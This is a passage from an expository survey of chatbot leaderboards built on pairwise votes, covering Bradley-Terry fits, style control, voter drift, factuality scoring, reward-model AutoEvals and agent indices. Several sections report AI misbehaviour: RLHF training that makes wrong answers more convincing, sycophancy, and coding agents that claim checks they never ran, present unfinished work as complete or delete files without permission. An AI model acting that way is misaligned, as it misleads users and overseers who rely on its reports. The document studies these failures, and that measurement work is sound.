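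Those simulations assumed that all judges agree on the true order and differ only in how well they see it. This is doubtful for human voters. Xu and colleagues point out that sensitivity is measured against the ranking the model has learned and doesn't measure correctness. A thoughtful voter whose tastes run against the majority's would therefore get a sensitivity near zero, like someone voting at random. Zhao and colleagues see the same problem with any filter based on agreement. They suggest asking voters for a short written reason, which may make careless people think or abstain but would probably also reduce the number of votes.

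### Two groups with opposite tastes

On a hypothetical site, 60% of voters like playful answers and 40% like formal ones. Chatbot A is the most playful, C is the most formal and B is in between. The first group prefers A to B and B to C at odds of 4 to 1, and the second group has the reverse preferences at the same odds. If voters compare every pair equally often, the scores are as follows.

| Chatbot | Playful group | Formal group | All votes together |
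|---|---|---|---|
| A | +241 | −241 | +35 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −241 | +241 | −35 |

Everyone on the site sees a large difference between A and C, but the combined scores make it look small. More votes would only make the estimate of the 35-point gap more precise. If the playful group shrank from 60% to 40% of voters, the ranking would reverse without any change in the chatbots or in any voter's preferences.

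Pairwise votes may not even show that such groups exist. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six chatbots, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. In another, ten small groups each have a different ranking. In both populations, exactly 60% of people prefer the chatbot with the earlier letter in any given pair, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same ranking, from A to F.

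Suppose people try the three top-ranked chatbots, A, B and C, and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the second population ends up with their favorite chatbot, but 40% of people in the first have to choose among the three they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability to prevent this. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, no more than 1/k of voters prefer the same lower-ranked chatbot to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% of voters prefer F to each of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third. One of their methods usually avoids this problem by building the ranking one chatbot at a time, choosing each to suit the voters poorly served by the chatbots already ranked.

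To see whether this matters in practice, they took the 20 top-rated chatbots in a set of about 140,000 Arena votes and computed a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They then simulated voters whose preferences clustered around those rankings. The Bradley-Terry ranking violated the condition for the top four and the top five when voters stayed close to their category's ranking, but not at all when voters varied a lot within each category. These groups are types of prompt, and one person may ask for both code and poems, so the simulation doesn't show that Arena's ranking shuts out any real group of people.

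The proposed methods also need several comparisons from each voter, which is more than Arena gets, and the site must choose each pair based on that voter's earlier votes.

### Differences between groups and individuals

Surveys that record who is voting find differences between groups, at least in how they rank models. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% among the youngest).

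*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of chatbots' ideas for marketing, found much smaller differences. Ratings were broadly similar across age groups from 25 to 64, and most scores were within 0.15, or 26 points. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each had fewer than 200 comparisons, so this may have been chance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a difference of 20 or 30 points can move a chatbot several places when many have similar scores. Free conversation may also bring out differences in taste that marketing ideas don't.

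In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles, and compared it with the overall ranking. The average Spearman correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, no better than a random order, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They concluded that one ranking fails to reflect what most people prefer.

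The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the personal rankings rest on few votes. Users averaged 59 prompts each across 20 chatbots, or about six battles per chatbot. If the chatbots' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points and a voter shared the crowd's tastes exactly, six battles per chatbot would leave a typical error of around 160 points in each personal score. That voter's ranking would correlate with the true one at only about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.43 for Elo isn't far below that, so differences in taste may account for only a small part of the gap.

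The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain by taste, since both methods used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues think that the Bradley-Terry model picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away. A simpler explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit is unstable with so few votes, because a chatbot that won its only battle can get an enormous score. Splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the chatbots separately from each half would help decide between these explanations. If personal tastes are strong, the two rankings should agree with each other better than either agrees with the crowd's.

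Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and writing style of a person's prompts. For 18 users left out of training, this reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. This points to some real differences between users. But they also used those 18 users to choose the design of the prediction model, which tends to make the results look better than they would for new users.

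### The case for an average

An average can be useful even if it doesn't describe any individual voter. A school that has to license one chatbot for all its pupils would reasonably want to know which one most of them would prefer. A newcomer who doesn't yet know their own tastes could use the same kind of information. In the example with playful and formal voters, it is useful to know that a random visitor prefers A to B 56% of the time.

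The average is also far more precise than most individual rankings. For someone with 59 votes, the crowd's ranking may well predict their next choice better than their own votes do, even if their tastes are somewhat unusual. A compromise is to estimate an overall score and adjust it for each group, as Petrova and colleagues did for age, ethnicity and politics. Their model shares information between groups, so a small group's adjustment doesn't depend only on its own few votes.

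It is less clear whether to average people's votes or the strength of their preferences. When votes are pooled, someone who slightly prefers A can cancel out someone who strongly prefers B. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A by a score gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. A wins 52.6% of the votes, but the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favors B.

If each person votes only once, no number of voters can settle which chatbot has the higher average. The divided population would give A 52.6% of the votes, but so would a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, by a gap of 0.10. Two independent votes per person would distinguish the two populations, because A would win both votes from 37% of people in the divided population but only 28% in the uniform one.

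Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times the same person must compare the same two chatbots on the same task. The simplest method estimates each person's gap and averages the estimates. The number of repeats it needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average strength that the ranking has to detect. Better methods need only about log(1/Δ) repeats, and they proved that no method can do better. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 repeats per person and task on average, though some people had to answer many more.

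The approach assumes that voters who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. A voter who picks B 95 times in 100 counts as caring a great deal, but may only be very good at noticing a trivial difference. A careless voter would count as indifferent. People asked to repeat a comparison may also remember their first choice and stick to it.

### Unchanged chatbots, harsher votes

Voters can also change over time. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of chatbots that never changed. These were either dated versions from AI companies or models with downloadable weights. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that voters judged often both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

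The choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Ties didn't increase either, so the additional rejections replaced decisive votes. In 2023, the stronger chatbot's share fell by up to 9 points in the first months and then partly recovered, but those months had few votes and a small set of early chatbots.

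Rejections might have increased because voters had become stricter, but other explanations were possible. Prompts might have become harder, companies might have changed how they ran the chatbots, or a new page design might have affected which button people pressed. Chen and colleagues checked each of these alternatives, then followed individual voters.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
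|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for language, content and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, active for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
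| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise in standards remained when Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes, so it didn't come only from stricter people replacing more lenient ones. New voters also arrived with higher standards. One explanation is that people had got used to better AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong chatbot in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the effect seems to build up slowly.

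Comparing votes by the same voter on the same pair is the most direct test, but it has only 11,642 votes and a standard error of 0.68. The weakest point in the analysis is that the prompts differed each time. The public log contains no text, only labels for features such as complexity, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. Under one standard assumption about such hidden features, they could explain the entire rise only if prompt features together accounted for 23% of the variation in these votes. The recorded features accounted for 2%, so prompts alone seem unlikely to explain the rise.

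The votes also can't show whether people came to expect more from an answer or got better at spotting its flaws. Either change would make them judge the same chatbot more harshly.

Over the same period, the chatbots on Arena improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

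Rising standards can also affect the scores if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each chatbot. Suppose A wins two thirds of its decisive votes against B, and 19% of all votes are ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, as in the 14 pairs, A's lead shrinks from 77 points to 68, although voters who choose between the two still prefer A just as often.

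### Correcting for the change

Chen and colleagues showed that unchanged chatbots can serve as a reference. To correct one chatbot's rejection rate, they estimated how much rejections had risen each month in pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that rise. They applied this correction to 18 chatbots with many votes. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and rejection rates rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Afterwards the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three chatbots still showed a clear increase and one a clear decrease.

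The correction works for any cause that affects all pairs alike. If harder prompts raised every chatbot's rejection rate equally, for example, the method would remove that increase too. But a company that wants to know whether people are satisfied today needs the uncorrected rate, because higher expectations affect satisfaction. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rates.

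A stricter reference would be a set of saved prompts and answers that voters see again at intervals, which would keep both the task and the chatbot fixed. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters separately, in every battle, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Voters could then say that both answers are bad and still record which one they prefer.

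## Position, style and errors that voters miss

A voter may favor an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as its length, its tidy headings or its position on the left. If a computer can record the feature, as it can with the number of words, the regression that computes the scores can estimate and remove its effect.

### Adding a column to the regression

In the basic fit, the log-odds that the first chatbot wins are s1 − s2. A covariate is an extra column of data that describes something else about the battle. With one covariate, z, the model becomes

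log-odds that 1 beats 2 = s1 − s2 + βz

The regression estimates the coefficient β and the scores together from the votes. The scores then compare chatbots as if z were zero in every battle.

Suppose chatbots A and B have met 1,000 times, and z is 1 if A's answer was longer and −1 if B's was.

| Longer answer | Battles | A's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| B's | 200 | 100 (50%) |

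Without the covariate, A wins 58% of the battles and leads by 56 points. With the covariate, the gap plus β must equal 0.405, the log-odds for 60%, and the gap minus β must equal zero, so both are 0.203, or 35 points. A would lead by 35 points if the answers were equally long. The other 21 points of its lead come from writing the longer answer more often.

This works only because B's answer was sometimes the longer one. If A's answer had been longer every time, the regression couldn't separate A's quality from the effect of length using these votes alone. It would have to estimate β from other pairs of chatbots, which assumes that length has the same effect for every pair.

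*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) similarly extends the regression to AI systems made of several parts. Each side of a battle gets a column for its model, one for its tools and so on, and the side's strength is the sum of their coefficients. A good search tool then gets credit for the wins it brings to a mediocre model. The sum leaves out interactions between parts, so a tool that helps only one model would get a misleading average score.

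### The style-control formula

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024. It uses four features of each answer: its length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature x, the covariate is the difference between the two answers as a share of their total,

z = (x1 − x2) / (x1 + x2)

rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The full model is

log-odds that 1 beats 2 = s1 − s2 + β1 z_length + β2 z_headings + β3 z_lists + β4 z_bold

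LMSYS published the coefficients below. The other columns show what an advantage of one standard deviation is worth between two equally strong chatbots.

| Feature | Coefficient | Points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

Length matters far more than the other style features. In a fit without length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

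If one answer has 600 words and the other 400, the difference is 0.2 of their combined length. If the standard deviation of that share were 0.3, the longer answer would get a bonus of about 29 points, which is more than many gaps between neighboring models on the leaderboard.

With style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Developers have a reason to train for style, since it wins votes. In April 2025, Arena said that a version of Llama 4 on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

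### Length as content

The length coefficient of 0.249 may partly reflect voters' preference for content that makes an answer longer. For example, a tenant may prefer a longer letter to a landlord because it cites the relevant clause of the lease. The regression controls for length but not for the clause, so it attributes part of the letter's quality to style and removes it from the score.

The votes in the example with A and B have two possible explanations. Voters may simply reward extra words, in which case A's lead of 35 points is fairer. Or A's answers may be longer because they contain more information, in which case the adjustment removes points A earned. Researchers could test these explanations by padding an answer without adding information, or shortening it without losing any, and asking people to compare the versions.

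Even if padding explained most of the effect, a single coefficient for all chatbots would correct too little for those that pad and too much for those that write long answers full of useful detail. Style control is best read as estimating only which chatbot would win if both wrote at the same length and with the same formatting, and if these features had the same effect for everyone.

Arena (2026) accepts that rewarding style isn't wrong, because a chatbot has to communicate well. It is more concerned that polish can hide errors, and it describes style as a proxy for that problem. This is a reasonable argument for adjusting rankings for style, but a weak one for treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, since a plain answer can also be wrong.

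On 26 August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the default on its search leaderboard, which ranks chatbots that search the web. It had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study how. One plausible reason is that longer search answers contain more of what the person asked for. In a later count, search answers averaged nearly ten checkable claims, versus five in ordinary chat.

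### Battles in the middle of a chat

Arena began inserting battles into direct chats in March 2026, and they now interrupt 10% of these chats. The person gets answers from two chatbots drawn at random. People can skip the vote, and Arena discards skipped battles, so every vote from these chats is decisive.

Before adding these votes to its leaderboards on 12 May, Arena found two biases it hadn't seen before. Voters favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena therefore added two variables to the fit for its text, image-input, search and document leaderboards.

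| Variable | What it marks | Bias it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| is_direct_battle | The battle took place inside a direct chat | Preference for the left answer |
| same_org_indicator | A chatbot has the same maker as the earlier turns | Advantage of that maker |

The regression predicts whether the left chatbot wins, so the first variable can measure a position bias. Its coefficient raises or lowers the left side's chances by the same amount in every direct battle.

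If each chatbot appears on the left half the time, a preference for the left gives none of them an advantage in the long run. The same-maker advantage is a bigger problem because it doesn't cancel out. Suppose it is worth 20 points, and one company's chatbots wrote the earlier turns in 40% of direct chats while another's wrote them in 5%. Over all their direct battles, the first company's chatbots would gain about 8 points on average and the second's about 1. Popularity would therefore raise a company's scores. The effect on the leaderboard would be smaller, because most chatbots also have votes from ordinary battles.

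The position and style variables remove biases without explaining them. People who never asked for a battle may click the first answer, on the left, to get on with their chat. Suppose 10% of voters do this and the rest prefer A to B 70% of the time, a lead of 147 points. A then wins 73% of its battles on the left and 63% on the right. The regression estimates a position bias of 40 points, but it puts A's lead at only 133 points because the careless clicks also lower A's average win rate across the two positions from 70% to 68%.

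The same-maker advantage, like the effect of length, has two possible explanations. People may like a familiar tone, or a chatbot may be better at continuing a conversation that another chatbot from the same maker began. The second kind of advantage is a real benefit to someone deciding whether to switch chatbots halfway through a task, but it makes sense to remove both kinds of advantage from a general ranking.

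### Why voters miss errors

False statements are harder to adjust for than length, because someone would first have to find them. A program can count the words in an answer about drug doses, but the vote doesn't show whether the voter knew the right dose.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people spot wrong answers from models before and after RLHF, a common training method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known solutions. The training made the answers more convincing but not correct more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

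Arena voters have one advantage over these participants, since a contradiction between the two answers signals that at least one is wrong. But voters may still be unable to tell which, and they don't have to spend even three minutes trying.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that people were less likely to identify factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

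Flattery has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. Adding a column for agreement with the user would also penalize chatbots for agreeing with users who are right, so the researcher would need to know which users are right to separate flattery from justified agreement.

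### Two million checked claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. For this ranking, it sampled about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from search. A program split each answer into single claims and kept those that could be checked on the web. It kept statements about a programming library's default settings, for example, but left out opinions and details of fictional characters. AI agents with search tools then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated those estimates against a set of verified claims.

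| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one such claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

If each claim had an independent 87% chance of being correct, only about half of answers with five claims would be free of errors (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share of error-free answers should be higher.

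Arena found only a weak positive correlation between chatbots' preference scores and their factuality scores. As Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Claims about law and government were the least reliable.

The weak correlation means that a preference score is a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation is less clear evidence that voters fail to notice errors, because they may notice a wrong date and still prefer the answer that solved their problem. They are also right to reject an answer that refuses to say anything, even though it contains no errors. The controlled experiments are better evidence on whether voters notice errors because they tested whether people could recognize a wrong answer.

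To combine the two, Arena fits one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimizing

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

with w normally at 25%. The answer with the higher average probability of truth wins the factuality comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it gets a tie when they are true overall and a loss when they are false. When neither makes any, the battle counts only through its vote. Arena says that a chatbot that isn't factual will be essentially unable to come first at this weight, and neither will one that never errs but doesn't help.

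Because the factuality score is an average over claims, an answer with nine true claims out of ten loses the comparison to an answer whose only claim is true, although the first may be far more informative. The average also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong birthday. The search agents can also be wrong, most likely on obscure topics where web pages repeat one another's mistakes.

The correction is off by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors have to select it in the leaderboard's filters. Most people who glance at the ranking will therefore see one based on preference alone.

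### Reward models that vote

Collecting enough votes to list a new chatbot can take days. AutoEvals, which began on 30 July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), produce a provisional score in under an hour. They use a reward model, an AI model that gives each answer a number for how much people are likely to prefer it. Arena trains it on millions of votes and then follows four steps:

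1. Take real prompts and answers from the site.
2. Have the new chatbot answer the same prompts, and put its answer in place of one of the two originals.
3. Have the reward model score both answers and convert the difference into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, become a 62% vote for the first.
4. Add these votes to the human votes on other chatbots and compute the scores as usual.

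To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank chatbots released later. This ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEvals identified the better model over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

These results are good for choosing a shortlist but less useful for deciding which chatbot ranks first, since the leading chatbots are often less than 10 points apart. A high correlation is also easier to reach when a list contains both strong and weak models, because most pairs are easy to order.

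More machine votes wouldn't solve this. With 100,000 votes on one pair, the usual formula gives an interval of about ±2 points, but if the reward model underrates an unfamiliar way of writing by 10 points, all 100,000 votes will share that bias because they reflect one fixed set of preferences. Real voters' tastes also change, so the model needs regular retraining, a difficulty that Arena acknowledges.

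AutoEvals, which are scores from a model trained to predict votes, address the shortage of votes but can't correct errors that voters miss. If voters prefer a confidently stated mistake, the model will learn to score it highly. AutoEvals also create a new way to game the scores, because anyone with access to a similar reward model could train a chatbot to score well on it. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them when enough human votes arrive, and the updates limit how long such a distortion could last.

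Arena found that its text reward model predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading chatbots did when asked to judge. Arena (2026) also reports that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, which makes them poor judges of comparisons that include their own answers.

### Watching agents at work

Side-by-side voting becomes impractical when a job takes an hour and produces dozens of files. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Mode, in which an AI agent carries out a task with tools such as web search and bash, a program for typing commands to a computer. People work with one agent at a time, and Arena (2026) ranks the models from what happens during the session. The first version used five signals:

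| Signal | What counts in the model's favor |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The person finally marks the task as a success |
| Praise against complaint | Messages with praise outnumber complaints |
| Steerability | The person accepts the fix after correcting the agent |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few attempts to recover from a failed command |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call tools that don't exist |

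Arena chooses the model for each session at random. The people and tasks that different models get are therefore similar on average, and a simple comparison estimates what the model contributed:

effect of model X = average result with X − average result if every model were equally likely

If 70% of tasks succeed with model X and 62% succeed across all models, X has an effect of +8 percentage points. Calculating this doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model or the product rule, because nobody compares two answers. The effect still depends on the other models, so adding stronger ones lowers it.

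The first three signals still depend on the person's opinion, but the last two capture mistakes the person might never see. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, and a person who doesn't notice will press the approve button.

Random assignment also can't correct for who gives feedback. Suppose two models each succeed in 70 of 100 tasks, and everyone whose task failed gives negative feedback. If all the satisfied users of one model give positive feedback but only half of the other's do, because the rest take the finished file and leave, the success rates among people who gave feedback would be 70% and 54%.

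The results depend heavily on how the signals are defined. The first steerability score measured only what happened after a correction. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would have scored 80%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would have scored zero. On 30 September, Arena changed the score to include every turn it can judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts. The bash signal had the same flaw, since a model that never made an error had nothing to recover from. It also counted some empty searches and correct tests as failures. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, as judged by a language model, and reported that many models changed rank.

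According to Arena, the current index uses four signals: task completion, praise against complaint, steerability and bash reliability. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), combining them changed which model came first. On 22 November, with over a million sessions and 69 models, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet was first and Fable was 8 points behind, so Fable's lead came from the other three signals. The typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so someone who only wants the task completed might reasonably choose Sonnet.

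### Actions the user didn't ask for

Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026 ranks models on unrequested actions, misattributions and false claims of completion. Its first version covered 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

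The most serious gap in voting is that voters can miss a false report. A person who reads "all tests passed" has no reason to complain and may even thank the agent, so a false report can raise a model's score for praise. The session's record of commands fills this gap by showing whether the tests ever ran.

Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult. An agent that deletes a temporary file it created an hour earlier has arguably done nothing wrong, and one that says "this should work now" may or may not be claiming to have tested it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a separate project with the same problem. Its language-model judge applies written rules to each session and records whether a behavior occurred and whether the decision was close. It rates a case as severe if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences,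 such as damage that is hard to undo.

The choice of which incidents to count can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model makes slightly exaggerated claims in 10% of sessions but never does serious damage, while another exaggerates in 4% and deletes important files in 1%. Counting every incident favors the second model, and counting only severe ones favors the first. An agent that asks permission before every step would do well under either rule, but many people would find using it tiresome.

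## Testing whether one score per chatbot fits

Style control adjusts for length and formatting, but it still gives each chatbot a single score, and single scores imply the product rule. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.49 million Arena votes and on seven sets of results from games such as chess and tennis, and rejected it for all eight datasets. With so many votes, a test can detect errors too small to matter, so where the rule fails and by how much are more useful to know than whether it is rejected.

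### Comparing direct and implied odds

Anyone with a table of votes can check the product rule for two chatbots, A and B, that have faced each other and a common opponent, C. The rule implies that A's log-odds against B equal A's log-odds against C minus B's log-odds against C. In the earlier example with 100 votes per pair, the implied figure is 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.44, while the direct votes, 60 to 40, give 0.41. With several common opponents, an analyst can average the implied figures, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

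Both figures are noisy, so a single pair is a weak test. A stronger test is to repeat the calculation for many pairs and plot the direct log-odds against the implied ones. The two figures come from different votes, so they need not agree. If the product rule holds, the points scatter around a line through zero with a slope of 1. A slope of 1.3 would mean that head-to-head votes are more lopsided than the results against other chatbots imply. Noise in the implied figures flattens the line, so a slope slightly below 1 is weak evidence against the rule.

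*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which uses AI judges, describes another check that predicts comparisons left out of the fit, once from the scores and once from each pair's raw win rate. If the raw win rates predict better, one score per chatbot probably misses some pattern in the comparisons.

### Votes between related chatbots

Bakshi and colleagues ran the first check on Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs by how closely the chatbots were related. They dropped ties and kept the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes.

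| Relation | Example | Pairs | Slope | Multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one chatbot | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.28 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.23 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) |
| Same maker, different generation | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.10 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) |
| Unrelated | | 2,465 | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |

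The multipliers come from a fit to all these votes at once, in which

log-odds that 1 beats 2 = k(s1 − s2)

and k is the multiplier for that type of pair. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which equals a lead of 105 points. The two models' results against the same other chatbots imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

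Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modeled with Davidson's formula | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each chatbot's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2025 votes, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

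The effect for versions depends a good deal on how ties are counted. Voters called a tie or rejected both answers in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated chatbots, and splitting those votes moves the odds closer to even.

Timing could also have produced the effect. Arena shows a new chatbot often, frequently against its predecessor, while voters and prompts keep changing. Fitting separate scores for each week, so that each pair is compared only with battles from the same week, barely changed the multipliers. Unrelated chatbots that joined within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so joining at about the same time is not enough to produce the effect.

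The 2025 votes cover 53 newer chatbots, but there are only a thirteenth as many of them. Together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). Each multiplier is uncertain, though, and with the 50-vote minimum used for 2024, the interval for the versions multiplier runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The replication supports the claim that the effect exists but gives only a rough estimate of its size in newer chatbots.

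### Why relatives get more decisive votes

Thurstone's correlation can explain the pattern, because noise that two answers share cancels out. With normal noise and equal dispersions, the multiplier is

k = √((1 − r0) / (1 − r))

where r is the correlation between relatives and r0 the correlation between unrelated chatbots. If r0 is zero, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of about 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for chatbots from the same maker. Unrelated chatbots probably share some noise too, which would make all three figures higher.

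Differences between prompts may partly cause this correlation. Suppose chatbot A leads its sibling by one unit of score on every prompt, so it wins 73% of their battles. Against an unrelated chatbot, A leads by three units on half the prompts and trails by one on the other half. Its average lead is also one unit, but it wins only 61% of those battles.

Bakshi and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each chatbot separate scores for 20 topics. If differences between topics had caused the effect, the multipliers should have fallen towards 1. In the 2025 votes they rose, from 1.24 to 1.46 for versions. Each topic still contains many kinds of prompt, so differences within topics could still cause the effect. Differences between voters could also cause it, if people who like one chatbot tend to like its sibling.

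Alternatively, voters may ignore what two answers have in common and judge them on the few details that differ. Votes were more decisive when the answers had similar wording. In the 2025 data, similar wording predicted decisiveness so well that knowing the chatbots' family added almost nothing, but in the 2024 data the family still helped. Neither result shows whether this way of judging or correlated noise is the cause, since similar answers would produce both.

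An error in the shape of the logistic curve explains little of the effect. The shape could matter because careless votes flatten large leads more than small ones, and relatives tend to have small leads. The slope of 1.08 among the closest fifth of unrelated pairs is some sign of this. But the unrelated pairs had a slope between 0.98 and 1.00 when Bakshi and colleagues gave them the same mix of leads as the relatives.

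Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposed a different account of how voters depart from the product rule. The log-odds of a vote are

default + b × true gap

where b measures how much attention voters give to the difference between the answers. The default covers influences such as position. In this model, a 50-50 split can mean that two answers are equally good or that voters missed an important difference. Such differences are often costly to check, like a subtle error in a fluent answer.

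Arena's votes are more lopsided between near-copies than between other chatbots when ties are left out, although limited attention seems to predict the opposite, because near-copies' differences are harder to notice. The tie button may partly explain this. Voters who notice no difference can call a tie, leaving the remaining votes to people who did notice one. That would also fit the higher share of ties between related chatbots.

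### What pairwise votes cannot identify

Pairwise votes can't measure attention and quality separately. If the default is zero, a 60% win rate could come from a quality gap of 0.41 with attention (b) at 1, or from a gap of 4.1 with b at 0.1. Xing proved that, without further restrictions, many sets of true qualities fit the same win rates equally well, so more votes of the same kind don't narrow them down.

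Response times might help, because a quick choice suggests a large difference between the options, which the choice alone does not. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times would be harder to use on Arena, where people spend much of the time reading, and long answers take longer to read.

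Pairwise votes can't reveal the correlations between chatbots either, although best-of-three choices can. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much this matters by predicting a person's choice between two items from the same person's ranking of four others. In one simulation with equally popular but strongly correlated items, a normal-noise model was right 50% of the time when trained on pairs, no better than guessing, and 79% when trained on best-of-three choices.

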